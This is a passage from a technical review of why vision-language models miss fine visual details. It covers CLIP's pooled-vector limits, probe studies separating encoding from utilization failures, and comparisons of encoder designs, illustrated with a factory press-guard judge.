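The newer results don't show the same relationship. Across the nine patterns in the table, the correlation between the best CLIP-type scores and the generative averages is about 0.1. The presence of a feature is one of the three hardest patterns for CLIP-type models and the easiest for generative ones. CLIP's weak patterns are therefore a poor guide to those of recent models. This doesn't refute the claim about LLaVA-1.5, because the two columns come from different sets of pairs and several of the generative models may use encoders unlike CLIP.

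A bigger problem is that MMVP includes only pairs that CLIP encodes alike, so it has no control group of equally difficult pairs that CLIP separates well. Without one, low scores on MMVP can't show that the errors happen because CLIP encodes the images alike. The selection also favours DINOv2, since it includes only pairs that DINOv2 tells apart, which matters when interpreting any rise in a model's score from mixing DINOv2's features with CLIP's.

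The similarity search also compared only CLIP's pooled vectors. LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch tokens instead, and these could differ between two images even if the pooled vectors were the same.

### The same encoder in a generative model

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, tested this by comparing one version of CLIP with three generative models that use its vision encoder with frozen weights. All four models therefore start from the same encoding of the image.

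The main test is What'sUp, a set of controlled photographs of household objects. In one photograph a mug is to the left of a plate, and in another it is to the right. The model has to choose which of the two descriptions matches each photograph. CLIP picks the description with the higher cosine similarity to the photograph. For the generative models, the researchers asked whether the photograph matches each description and used the probability of "Yes" as the score.

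The table gives pair accuracy in percent, where guessing would yield 25%. What'sUp has two subsets with different objects. The last column is MMVP, with its questions rewritten as descriptions.

| Model | Left or right, subset A | On or under | Left or right, subset B | In front or behind | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.9 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 7.8 | 14.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 93.2 | 52.4 | 97.1 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
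| Phi-3-V | 95.1 | 58.3 | 100 | 26.5 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-3-V | 96.1 | 64.1 | 100 | 47.1 | 50.0 |

CLIP's 1.9% is far below chance. It chose correctly for 49.0% of the individual photographs in that subset, so it must have got exactly one photograph right in about 94% of the pairs, which means it chose the same description for both. This is expected from the bound on similarity scores if the photographs' vectors are close together. LLaVA-1.5 had the same encoder and got 93.2% of the pairs right, so the encoder had captured the difference between left and right, but CLIP's way of comparing images with text failed to use it.

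The result is much less dramatic on MMVP. LLaVA-1.5 still failed on 64% of the pairs, and these failures could come from the encoder or the language model. LLaMA-3-V, which has a different language model, got 50.0% of the pairs right. If it answered at random whenever it couldn't distinguish the two images, it distinguished them in about a third of the pairs. If it gave both images the same answer in those cases, it distinguished them in half. Either way, the frozen encoder retained the detail in a good share of the pairs, which Tong and colleagues had chosen because CLIP seemed blind to their differences.

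Even these scores may understate what the encoder holds. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 directly whether one object was in front of or behind the other, and graded its written answer, its pair accuracy on that subset rose from 52.9% to 97.1%. With written answers, LLaMA-3-V fell from 100% to 46.1% on left and right in subset B. The researchers used the wording that worked best for each model, which is reasonable for testing what the encoder holds but would overstate the accuracy of a judge whose developer hadn't tuned the prompt.

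MMVP scores also depend on procedure. Tong and colleagues measured 24.7% for LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues later measured 36.0%, but they used a smaller version of the model, corrected some mislabelled images and scored the answers differently. It isn't clear how much each change contributed to the difference.

### Where the detail sits

This version of CLIP turns an image into 576 patch tokens of 1,024 numbers each, and a class token that becomes the pooled vector. The patch tokens therefore have far more room for detail. To test whether this matters, Li and colleagues retrained two versions of LLaVA-1.5 in the same way, except that one gave its language model all the patch tokens and the other gave it only the class token. Pair accuracy on left and right in subset A was 68.9% with the patch tokens and 8.7% with only the class token. Both versions used a training method that needed less compute,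 which is probably why 68.9% is below 93.2%. On in front or behind, accuracy was 72.5% with the patch tokens and 12.7% with only the class token.

This is good evidence that the patch tokens contain something the class token lacks, or at least something a language model can't easily learn to read from the class token. A training failure alone can't show which explanation is right.

Experiments gave little support to some other explanations for CLIP's failure. Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on LLaVA-1.5's training data, including wrong captions in which "left" replaced "right", and its pair accuracy stayed below 2% in subset A. Giving it patch tokens raised this to 9.7%. Adding information about each patch's position raised it to 22.3%, still slightly below chance. Replacing CLIP's text encoder with a much stronger one, derived from a language model, lowered it to 10.7%. Li and colleagues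 acknowledge that these experiments were small compared with CLIP's original training, so they don't rule out that better data from the start would help.

One experiment used LLaVA-1.5 as a similarity scorer. The model took the image and a text prompt and output a single vector, which the researchers compared with the vectors of the two descriptions. Pair accuracy was 95.1% when the prompt included a question such as "Is the mug to the left of or to the right of the plate?" and 0% when it only told the model to represent the image. The effect was smaller on MMVP, where the scores were 30.0% with the question and 9.3% without it.

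So a single vector can hold the detail if the model receives the question before computing the vector. CLIP compresses the image before any question arrives. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) offers a possible reason why details such as position get lost. Its analysis of CLIP found mostly colours and simple patterns in the early layers, objects in the middle layers and whole scenes in the late layers, and the pooled vector comes from the final layer.

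Left and right may also be unusually easy to recover from patch tokens. The tokens come in a fixed order, so if one on the left encodes "mug" and one on the right encodes "plate", the language model can work out the arrangement from their positions, without any token encoding the relation itself. But it can detect an open guard only if at least one token changes when the guard moves. The 93.2% figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to small physical details. MMVP, where scores are much lower, is the better comparison for those.

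### What this means for the two kinds of judge

A judge that scores images by similarity uses the pooled vector directly, so it has the same weakness. Before using the judge as a filter, a developer can check for this with little effort by collecting pairs like the two press photographs and comparing their scores.

Recent attempts to improve CLIP with a little extra training haven't removed the problem. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 24.2% on the 135 pairs of MMVP-VLM with a large CLIP model, against 19.0% for a rival method. When they put their improved encoder into LLaVA-1.5, the model's results on eight benchmarks showed no net change. That is weak evidence about the encoder's importance, since the improvement was small and the rest of LLaVA-1.5, including its language model, wasn't retrained to use the new vectors.

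Similarity scorers also have a limit on the text side. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) altered the captions of 22,000 images so that they no longer matched, then compared CLIP's scores for the original and altered captions. The median fell only from 0.303 to 0.294. The captions averaged 150 words and CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, so in 43% of cases the alteration came after the cut-off and couldn't affect the score. A filter of this kind would accept a long caption with a false statement about the guard near the end, even if its image vectors were perfect.

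Generative judges have a better chance of catching the detail, and Li and colleagues' experiments with and without a question are another reason to name it in the policy. A similarity scorer that uses the question when encoding an image could get some of the same benefit, but it would have to re-encode every image for each new question, losing much of the speed that makes such scorers attractive as filters.

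A generative judge may still miss the open guard. The three models compared failed on between half and about two thirds of the MMVP pairs, and Li and colleagues make no claim about models with other encoders.

### How newer models do

The scores of GPT-4V and LLaVA-1.5 are now out of date. In Basappa and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered an average of 71.0% of pairs correctly across the nine patterns, Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 69.3%. Llama 3.2 90B scored highest, with 84.2%, and Grok 4 lowest, with 39.7%. This order is surprising because, of these models, only GPT-4o is older than Llama 3.2. GPT-4 graded the answers, which may have added errors, and the benchmark has been public since 2024, so some models may have been trained on it.

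Most later papers report the share of individual questions answered correctly, which makes the scores look higher. *Visual-OPSD* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.3% for GPT-5 and 84.7% for GPT-4o. *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 85% for two newer models, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. These figures can be compared with the volunteers' 95.7%, but not with GPT-4V's 38.7%.

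Basappa and colleagues' percentages for GPT-4o work out to 255 correct answers out of 300 but 107 correct pairs out of 150. In 41 of the 43 pairs it missed, it got one image right. A judge that can't see the difference between two images would produce this pattern, but so would one that makes independent mistakes on 15% of questions, which would get exactly one image right in about 38 pairs. If the 2026 models' errors are spread similarly, their 85% accuracy on single questions corresponds to a pair accuracy of a little over 70%. That is nearly double GPT-4V's score but still some 20 points below people's. Scores have hardly moved since GPT-4o, and mislabelled images may account for a little of the remaining error.

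*ResVision* also directly examines the patch tokens of a current model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Zhan and colleagues compared its tokens for two patterns of fine stripes that were identical except that light and dark were swapped. The encoder's first layer separated the two patterns clearly, but its final tokens for them were almost the same once more than two stripes fit within the width of a token, which is a representation failure.

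A counting test had the opposite result. The images showed between 6 and 20 objects in a row that spanned ten tokens. A linear classifier trained on the final tokens identified the number every time, while the language model was right in only 26.7% of cases with ten objects and in none with more. The classifier's task was easier, because it chose among only seven possible numbers and could have relied on how crowded the row was. Even so, the tokens contained information about quantity that the model's answers didn't reflect.

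The gap between models and people is larger on harder tests. *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions on basic visual skills such as following a path through a maze. In January 2026, people scored 94.1% and the best closed model scored 49.7%. By November, Kimi-K3 reached 55.1% when it answered directly. Zhan and colleagues raised this to 74.1% just by resizing each picture according to how much fine detail it contained, and to 80.8% by also letting the model zoom in while keeping the whole picture in view. Resizing adds no new information to a picture, so the evidence for many of these answers was already in the original image, but the model didn't use it.

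## Visual evidence that is encoded but not used

The linear classifier that counted objects from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's tokens, while the model itself miscounted them, is a probe. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of an image from a frozen model's internal vectors. To test the press judge, a developer could collect its vectors for a few thousand photographs, train a probe on most of them to predict whether the guard is open, and test it on the rest. If the probe is right 95% of the time while the judge outputs "safe" every time, the judge probably has a utilization failure.

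### How a probe can mislead

A probe can seem to find evidence that isn't there. If most of the open guards were photographed in one dim factory, the probe may have learned to detect dim light. With enough weights and examples, it may also fit chance patterns in its training data. The usual control for chance patterns is to shuffle the labels, retrain the probe and measure its score when there is nothing real to learn. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) did this 1,000 times for each probe and used as its reference the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. Shuffling doesn't show whether the probe relies on dim light, because it also breaks the link between light and label. To check that, the developer needs pairs of photographs that differ only in whether the guard is open.

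A probe can also miss evidence that is encoded. A linear probe finds a property only if some weighted sum of the vector's numbers reveals it. Many researchers average all the patch tokens before probing, which removes most of the information about where things are. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* probed averaged features from the encoders of recent models, including Gemma 4, and cautions that a score near the shuffled reference doesn't necessarily mean the information is absent.

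### The first comparisons

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested models on drawings of simple shapes. In two small models, probes on the encoders' averaged features scored at least 99.47% on two of the tasks, deciding whether two circles touch or overlap and counting how often two lines cross. The models' own answers were less accurate. Phi-3.5, which has a CLIP encoder, answered 73.21% of the circle questions correctly and 33.14% of the line questions, where guessing would give 33.33%. A small LLaVA-OneVision model with a SigLIP encoder scored 83.63% and 37.78%.

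The comparison favored the probes because they had trained on thousands of these drawings and the models had not. The probes' accuracy also depended on which drawings they trained on. A probe trained on circles that nearly touched made no errors on circles further apart, but one trained on the easier, more widely spaced circles did poorly on those that nearly touched.

*Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) probes several points along the path from image to answer. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, in percent. Guessing would score about 7% on the breeds and species tasks and 25% on the last two.

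| Task | Probe on encoder | Probe on connector | Probe on language model's output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 98.0 | 97.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1 | 88.0 | 30.0 | 27.3 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 |

On breeds and species, nearly all of the loss occurs after the connector. In the related LLaVA-NeXT, increasing the language model from 7 to 34 billion parameters raised accuracy on dog breeds from 31.0% to 49.4%, still well below the encoder probe, which stayed at about 91%. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data is the cause, because only 0.17% of LLaVA's examples concerned dog breeds.

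Chandhok and colleagues' own figures contradict their claim that position errors come from the encoder. The language model gets all its information about a picture from the encoder, and it scored only 25.6% without an image. LLaVA-1.5 answered 63.0% of the questions correctly, so the encoder's vectors must have held the evidence for many answers that the probe got wrong. The probe probably missed this evidence because Chandhok and colleagues averaged the patch tokens before probing them. LLaVA-1.5 also got over 90% of left-or-right pairs right in Li and colleagues' same-encoder comparison.

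Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested vision encoders on most of their tasks without training a probe. In one task, a dot marks a point in a photograph, and four lettered dots mark candidate matches in a second photograph of the same scene, taken in different light or from another angle. They picked the candidate whose patch vector from a frozen CLIP encoder was most similar to that of the reference point, and this was right 53.2% of the time. The full model built on that encoder scored 18.1% with the images and 24.5% with a blank image. In general, the models' letter choices followed much the same pattern with and without the image, which suggests that they came largely from the language prior.

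This comparison also favours the direct readout, which receives the positions of the dots, while the full model has to find them in the picture. But the follow-up experiments suggest that the language model also contributes to the gap. The patch vectors mostly remained good enough for the task throughout the connector and the language model. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples helped only a little. The researchers then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector or the language model on 5,000 examples, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest gain on most tasks. It also made the language model attend more to the marked points, so finding them had probably been part of the difficulty.

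Studies of other tasks report similar results. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), which probed four models for the slant of textured surfaces, places the bottleneck where the encoder's output meets the language model. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the deeper layers of several models often attend to the right part of the image even when the answer is wrong. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that a language model can refine the visual information it receives, though some of that information makes its perception worse.

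### Estimating the share of errors

A probe may fail on the same images as a model, so the gap between their accuracies doesn't show how many of the model's errors are utilization failures. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman and colleagues therefore probed for evidence behind individual errors. They asked two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, to identify the colour, material or shape of an object in a photograph, choosing from 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes. The photographs, about 6,000 of them, came from a collection in which people had marked the objects and labelled their attributes.

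Their probe, VELens, uses a technique called the logit lens. A language model normally turns its final vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same calculation to vectors from earlier layers, and VELens uses it on the image tokens. Suppose the question is about the colour of a yellow car. For each token that covers the car, VELens checks where "yellow" ranks among the colour words. If it ranks above 8 of the 10 other colours, the token scores 0.8. VELens averages these scores over the car to get one number per layer, and a logistic regression uses these numbers to predict whether the evidence for "yellow" is present. A separate probe checks whether the tokens represent a car at all, and an error counts as a utilization failure only if both probes give positive results.

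The best combination of probes had an area under the curve of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen. The area is roughly the probability that the combination scores an attribute the object has higher than one it lacks. Shape was harder to detect than colour or material, probably because a small patch can reveal colour or material, while shape requires the object's outline.

By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were utilization failures.

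### Bounds for an imperfect probe

Since the probe makes mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also derived bounds on the true share. They edited each image in two ways that leave the right answer unchanged, one making the evidence weaker and the other making it stronger. Let n be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence in the original image, and n₋ the share after the weakening edit. Let d be the share in which it does find evidence, so d = 1 − n, and d₊ the share after the strengthening edit. If μ is the true share of utilization failures, the theorem states that

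1 − n/n₋ ≤ μ ≤ d/d₊

The theorem assumes that the probe works at least as well on the original images as on the edited ones. It must output "absent" at a rate of at least n₋ when the evidence is absent from the model's vectors, and "present" at a rate of at least d₊ when the evidence is there.

A share 1 − μ of the errors are representation failures, and the probe outputs "absent" for at least a fraction n₋ of those, so n is at least n₋(1 − μ). Rearranging gives the lower bound. The upper bound follows in the same way from the errors where the evidence is present.

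Suppose the press judge has made 1,000 errors about guards, and the probe finds no evidence in 30% of them. That share rises to 80% when the developer blurs the guard and falls to 10% when the developer highlights it. The lower bound on the share of errors that are utilization failures is 1 − 0.30/0.80, or 62.5%, and the upper bound is 0.70/0.90, or 77.8%. Between 625 and 778 of the errors would then be utilization failures.

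In the experiment, the weakening edit added noise to the object, and the strengthening edit blurred everything around it. The lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Blurring the surroundings raised LLaVA's detection rate by only about 2 points, so the upper bound for LLaVA is close to 100% and rules out very little.

The lower bound depends on how much noise the researchers add. They chose a moderate level, at which people can still recognize the object. Much heavier noise would have put LLaVA's bound above 80%, but it would also have made the assumption harder to believe, because the probe would have to output "absent" almost every time the evidence was missing.

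The assumption could fail even with moderate noise. Suppose the vectors for a wooden table encode only that it is a table. "Wood" may still rank high because many tables are wooden, and the probe would wrongly detect evidence of the material. Noise would hide the table as well as the wood, so the probe would return "absent" more often for the noisy image than for the original, and the lower bound would be too high. But the language model can use the same association and would often correctly answer "wood", so such cases should be less common among its errors.

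Veikherman and colleagues found support for the diagnosis by increasing the text's attention to the object's image tokens. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had detected evidence and 12% of those where it hadn't, but it also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. More attention can't add evidence to the tokens, so each correction in the 12% was either a lucky change of answer or a case where the probe had missed evidence. About three quarters of the supposed utilization failures remained, so too little attention to the right region was at most part of the problem.

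### Things with names and things without

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models fail to use visual evidence they have because they compare things by naming them. If the tokens for part of one picture lead to the word "pedal", the model can match that part by name to a pedal in another picture. When the part has no name, the model uses the same strategy with vague or invented descriptions and misses the visual difference.

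Shahgir and colleagues tested this with matching tasks like Fu and colleagues', in which the model must find an item marked in one image among four candidates in a second. They compared named parts, such as a bicycle's pedal, with unnamed points, such as the joint between two tubes of the frame. They also compared ten common shapes with random squiggles, and the faces of celebrities with those of invented people. Their probe compared the vectors of the marked regions directly. The table shows the percent accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL. Guessing would give 25%.

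| Items to match | Immediate answer | Answer after written reasoning | Probe, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Unnamed points | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Celebrities' faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Invented people's faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The results on parts and shapes fit the explanation well. With written reasoning, the model came within 3.3 points of the probe on named parts but stayed 13.7 points behind on unnamed points. Written reasoning lowered its accuracy on squiggles by 19.4 points, as one would expect if the model was trying to describe shapes it had no words for.

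The face results fit this pattern less well. Both the model and the probe were far worse at matching invented people than celebrities, so the gap between them hardly changed (7.6 points for celebrities and 8.4 for invented people). For this model, much of the difficulty with unfamiliar faces seems to come from the vectors themselves. In the smaller Qwen3-VL models, the gap was clearly wider for unfamiliar faces.

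Under the logit lens, one of Gemma 3's tokens for a star had an unrelated top word for about 30 layers, then descriptions such as "pointed", and finally "star". A token for a squiggle led to "legs".

If missing names are the problem, supplying them should help. Shahgir and colleagues trained small models to name each squiggle, without ever requiring them to compare two images. Before this training, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL matched 29.0% of squiggles correctly. Afterwards, it matched 62.8% when the names were random strings such as "0QK2Z2", 70.2% with human names and 86.0% with the names of ordinary objects. Its written reasoning then compared names, for example that the marked item is a brick and choice D is a brick, so the answer is D. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 also improved, from 30.5% to between 41.0% and 65.1%, with random strings working best. Learning the names also gave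 both models practice at telling the squiggles apart, which may account for some of the improvement.

The models did not need names to match shapes. After fine-tuning directly on matching, with 1,000 pairs of images, the same two models both reached 98.7% accuracy on squiggles they had never encountered. On medium-difficulty mazes, which look nothing like squiggles, Qwen's accuracy rose from 28.6% to 90.5% and Gemma's from 31.9% to 99.3%. Since the models had no names for the new shapes, they must have learned to compare the shapes themselves. Qwen also matched better than it had after learning ordinary names, even though its tokens led to less distinctive words.

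Fine-tuning on one kind of comparison may therefore improve a judge on others, but the gains were smaller for comparisons less like those used in training. After training on squiggles, Qwen gained 16 points on faces and 10.7 on parts of real objects, while Gemma gained 8.7 and 5.8, respectively.

### Whether the training objective is to blame

The high share of utilization failures largely rules out the encoder and its pretraining as the cause of errors about colours, materials and simple shapes. But captions often mention these properties and, as Kamath and colleagues found, hardly ever mention what is absent, so the estimates of 84.4% and 70.0% can't be assumed to apply to a missing guard.

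VELens can also test only for features that can be named. It could check for "yellow" on the mesh panel, but not for a slight misalignment that has no common name. Veikherman and colleagues acknowledge that their probe would need an extension to handle relations between regions, so it can't yet test whether the panel covers the opening. Details that captions leave out are therefore among the hardest for this method to measure.

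The models in these studies are also small, most with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger language models seem to make better use of the same evidence. From the 2-billion to the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the gap between the probe and the better of the two answers fell from 11.3 to 3.3 points on named parts, and from 18.0 to 13.7 on unnamed points. As utilization improves, representation failures make up a larger share of the remaining errors. If a judge makes 70 utilization errors and 30 representation errors, and a better language model halves the utilization errors, the share due to representation rises from 30% to 46%.

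A capable language model can also hide weaknesses in the encoder. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) restricted how visual tokens in three CLIP-based models could draw on context and found that the language model largely made up for the loss. VELens looks for evidence inside the language model, which may have made some of that evidence easier to read.

Even when the encoder captures the visual evidence, training on captions may have led the rest of the system to rely on names. A captioning objective rewards a model for producing words that match an image, and comparing two shapes that have no name doesn't lower the loss. Shahgir and colleagues attribute this shortcut to the standard sequence of pretraining and instruction tuning. Their fine-tuning results show that the shortcut is learned and that training can overcome it, but they didn't train a model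 from scratch without captions, so they can't establish which stage produced it.

If the press judge's tokens differ between open and closed guards, fine-tuning its language model on pairs of such photographs is a promising repair. The developer should check for a difference by probing the tokens without averaging them, because only one or two may differ. Even a judge that uses the evidence to detect an open guard may give it no weight when judging the picture.

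## Whether a different encoder, or none, removes the blind spots

If a judge's patch tokens are nearly the same for open and closed guards, fine-tuning the language model won't help much, and the developer has to change how the system encodes images. The developer can add features from a second encoder, choose an encoder trained with several losses, use features from an earlier layer of the encoder, train a new encoder together with the language model, or use no encoder.

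### Adding a second encoder

After finding the CLIP-blind pairs, Tong and colleagues tried to fill CLIP's gaps with features from DINOv2. DINOv2 learns by self-supervision, meaning its training tasks come from the images themselves. One task is to predict the features of hidden patches, so training can reward the encoder for capturing details that no caption mentions.

They called the method a mixture of features. In the simplest version, each patch's vector is a weighted sum of its CLIP and DINOv2 vectors. They trained LLaVA, the predecessor of LLaVA-1.5, with different weightings of the two vectors. The table gives LLaVA's pair accuracy on MMVP, in percent, and its score on an instruction-following test for each weighting.

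| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 100% | 13.4 | 68.5 |

Instruction following got worse as the share of DINOv2 rose, probably because CLIP was trained to align its vectors with text and DINOv2 was not. The gain on MMVP is hard to interpret because every score in the table is below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that gives the same answer to both images in every pair scores zero, so answering more randomly would also have raised the score. The choice of pairs also favours DINOv2.

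A second version keeps both sets of patch tokens and interleaves them in their original spatial order. In LLaVA, it scored 16.7% on MMVP with no loss in instruction following. In LLaVA-1.5, it raised MMVP accuracy only from 24.7% to 28.0%, a gain of five pairs out of 150, and lowered the instruction-following score from 84.7 to 82.7. The mixed version received smaller images, which may have lowered its scores.

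Replacing a contrastive encoder with a self-supervised one can make a model much worse at reading text in images. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a system with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, scored 11.9% on TextVQA, while a system with the same language model and a smaller contrastive encoder scored 21.1%. Both did badly on questions about documents, scoring 8.1% and 9.6% respectively.

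A new encoder may change little for judges that compare whole images by similarity. *Same Space or Not* (2026) tests whether encoders can find the one view of a scene that contradicts three others, using a rule that picks the view least similar to the rest. Nine CLIP encoders were right 19.0% to 21.7% of the time, and four ordinary vision transformers were right 19.6% to 21.2% of the time, all below the 25% expected from guessing. The rule probably responds more to the camera angle than to the contradiction.

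### Combined losses and earlier layers

SigLIP 2 trains one encoder with several objectives. Besides the sigmoid loss, it uses a decoder that learns to predict captions and link descriptions to regions of the image. Late in training, it adds self-supervised losses similar to DINOv2's. Both additions could in principle help with the guard, since the decoder ties words to places in the image and the self-supervised losses don't need words. But Sarridis and colleagues' results for one large SigLIP 2 model suggest that combining these objectives doesn't stop an encoder from relying on easy cues.

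Meta's Perception Encoder is trained with a contrastive loss, but its developers found that the best features for many tasks were in its intermediate layers, which fits Zhan and colleagues' results with fine stripes. The developers then tuned the encoder further to bring those features to its output. Reading an earlier layer can recover a detail that later layers discard, but not one that the encoder never learned to extract. The earlier layer's features may also be harder for the language model to interpret.

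### Training the encoder jointly, or dropping it

Some recent models don't use a pretrained encoder. Kimi K3, an open model, has an encoder trained from random weights together with the language model. Google's Gemma 4 12B has no separate encoder. It projects patches of pixels almost directly into the language model, whose layers learn to interpret them. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling also has no encoder, but its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has a vision encoder with 292 million parameters.

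These models can't settle whether pretraining causes blind spots, because they also differ in data, size and computing budget.

In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison at Meta and New York University. They trained every part of every model from scratch, including the language model, on shared sources of data. They matched the models' lifetime compute, the total computation across all training stages except the final instruction tuning, which every model received. A model with a pretrained encoder therefore had less computation left for learning from images and text together. Most earlier comparisons did not count the compute used to pretrain the encoder, although SigLIP 2, for example, was trained on 40 billion image-text samples.

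### Four objectives on one architecture

Brown and colleagues pretrained the same 400-million-parameter encoder in four ways: with a contrastive loss, with self-supervision similar to DINOv2's, with ordinary captioning, and with CapPa, the captioning method that often hides the whole caption from the decoder. They then connected each encoder to a 1.7-billion-parameter language model and trained the two together. Pretraining took 15% of the lifetime budget. The table shows accuracy in percent on 16 benchmarks, grouped into four categories.

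| Encoder | Average | General | Knowledge | Text and charts | Vision-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 49.0 | 60.3 | 41.4 | 43.4 | 51.1 |
| Contrastive | 47.5 | 59.4 | 40.3 | 40.3 | 50.2 |
| Contrastive, kept frozen | 45.5 | 56.5 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 48.8 |
| Self-supervised | 49.3 | 60.6 | 41.3 | 39.8 | 55.5 |
| Captioning | 48.3 | 58.6 | 41.2 | 39.8 | 53.3 |
| CapPa | 47.2 | 58.7 | 39.8 | 40.1 | 50.1 |

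Among the encoders that kept learning, the averages differ by at most 2.1 points. Brown and colleagues conclude that an encoder trained from scratch is on par with pretrained ones. The self-supervised encoder had the highest average. Before the joint training, however, it was the worst at recognizing ImageNet objects, with 61.5% accuracy compared with 73.0% for the contrastive one. It read about as well as the others, so self-supervised pretraining doesn't have to make a model bad at reading if the encoder can keep learning.

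Most of the self-supervised encoder's lead on vision-centred questions comes from one benchmark about three-dimensional space, and the lead disappeared with a language model of 4 billion parameters. With that model, the from-scratch encoder averaged 51.2%, against 48.1% for self-supervision, 46.6% for captioning and 46.5% for the contrastive loss. But pretraining took up about 27% of the training budget at that size. When Brown and colleagues raised the share to 30% with the smaller language model, the contrastive and captioning encoders also fell about 2.5 points behind the from-scratch encoder. The wider gap at 4 billion parameters may therefore come mostly from the reduced time for joint training.

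A developer can often download a pretrained encoder for free. Brown and colleagues tested this case by keeping the joint training fixed and varying only the length of contrastive pretraining. Compared with the shortest pretraining, the longest used more than six times as much computation and raised ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4%, but average accuracy on the 16 benchmarks fell from 43.2% to 41.6%. An encoder with no pretraining averaged 43.5% on those benchmarks.

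The 16 benchmarks include MMVP, scored here by individual question, so guessing gives 50%. With the smaller language model and the 15% share, the from-scratch encoder scored 57.0%, the contrastive one 60.0%, both captioners 59.3% and the self-supervised one 62.3%. MMVP has only 300 questions, so each score has a margin of error of more than 5 points, and the results are weak evidence for any ranking. They do show that none of the five starting points produced a model that reliably noticed the differences MMVP tests. A model that scores 57% on single questions can get both questions right in as few as 14% of pairs.

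On SugarCrepe, where the model must choose between a true caption and a slightly altered one, the objective also made little difference. Brown and colleagues averaged the categories that replace or swap something, leaving out those that can be answered from the text alone. All the encoders scored between 78.4% and 79.9%. With an unrelated image, the models still scored 64% to 65%, so the right image added only about 14 or 15 points. A model with no encoder scored 79.5%, even though it was more than 5 points worse than the model with the from-scratch encoder on the 16 benchmarks. SugarCrepe apparently doesn't detect even a substantial difference in what a model can see.

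### What happens without an encoder

Dropping the encoder made models worse, mainly at reading. The next table compares designs that use the smaller language model and a quarter of the previous budget. Scores are again in percent. Each of the last three designs adds 400 million parameters, as many as the encoder has.

| Design | Average | Text and charts | Vision-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained from scratch | 44.4 | 38.2 | 46.5 |
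| No encoder | 39.0 | 25.2 | 45.0 |
| No encoder, wider language model | 38.6 | 29.3 | 42.2 |
| Image-only modules in the first eight layers | 45.0 | 36.0 | 50.4 |
| Image-only modules in the last eight layers | 35.1 | 23.3 | 43.3 |

The wider language model did no better on average, so size alone doesn't explain the encoder's advantage. Parameters that only image tokens use did help. Brown and colleagues put them inside the language model, as small networks that process image tokens alongside the shared parameters. These networks worked as well as a separate encoder when placed in the first eight layers, but in the last eight they made results worse than having no encoder at all.

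The gap also narrowed with more training. With the 4-billion-parameter language model, the encoder's lead fell from 6.8 points to 2.8 as the training budget grew tenfold. Across several larger models, the encoder-free design needed roughly three times as much computation as the encoder-based design to reach the same average score.

Larger images can also make up for the missing encoder. Inkling processes patches with a small network that combines neighbouring pixels in stages. Brown and colleagues gave a similar network 640-by-640-pixel images, which it compressed into 256 tokens. It matched the from-scratch encoder at 40.2%, but that encoder received only 224-by-224-pixel images. For the press, the higher resolution could matter more than the choice of design, because a gap 25 pixels wide in a 640-pixel image would be less than 9 pixels wide at 224.

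### When the language model comes first

Developers usually build generative judges from a language model already trained on text. Brown and colleagues tested this setup by training a language model on a trillion tokens of text before adding images. The contrastive encoder now averaged 43.5%, against 48.6% for an encoder trained from scratch, even though the contrastive encoder's pretraining didn't count towards the budget. On text and charts, the contrastive encoder scored 29.3%, against 38.9% for the one trained from scratch.

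Some of this gap came from the training settings. Tripling the learning rate of the vision part raised the contrastive encoder's average to 46.1% and the from-scratch encoder's to 49.4%. The remaining 3.3-point gap is larger than the 1.5-point gap between the two encoders when the language model also started from scratch.

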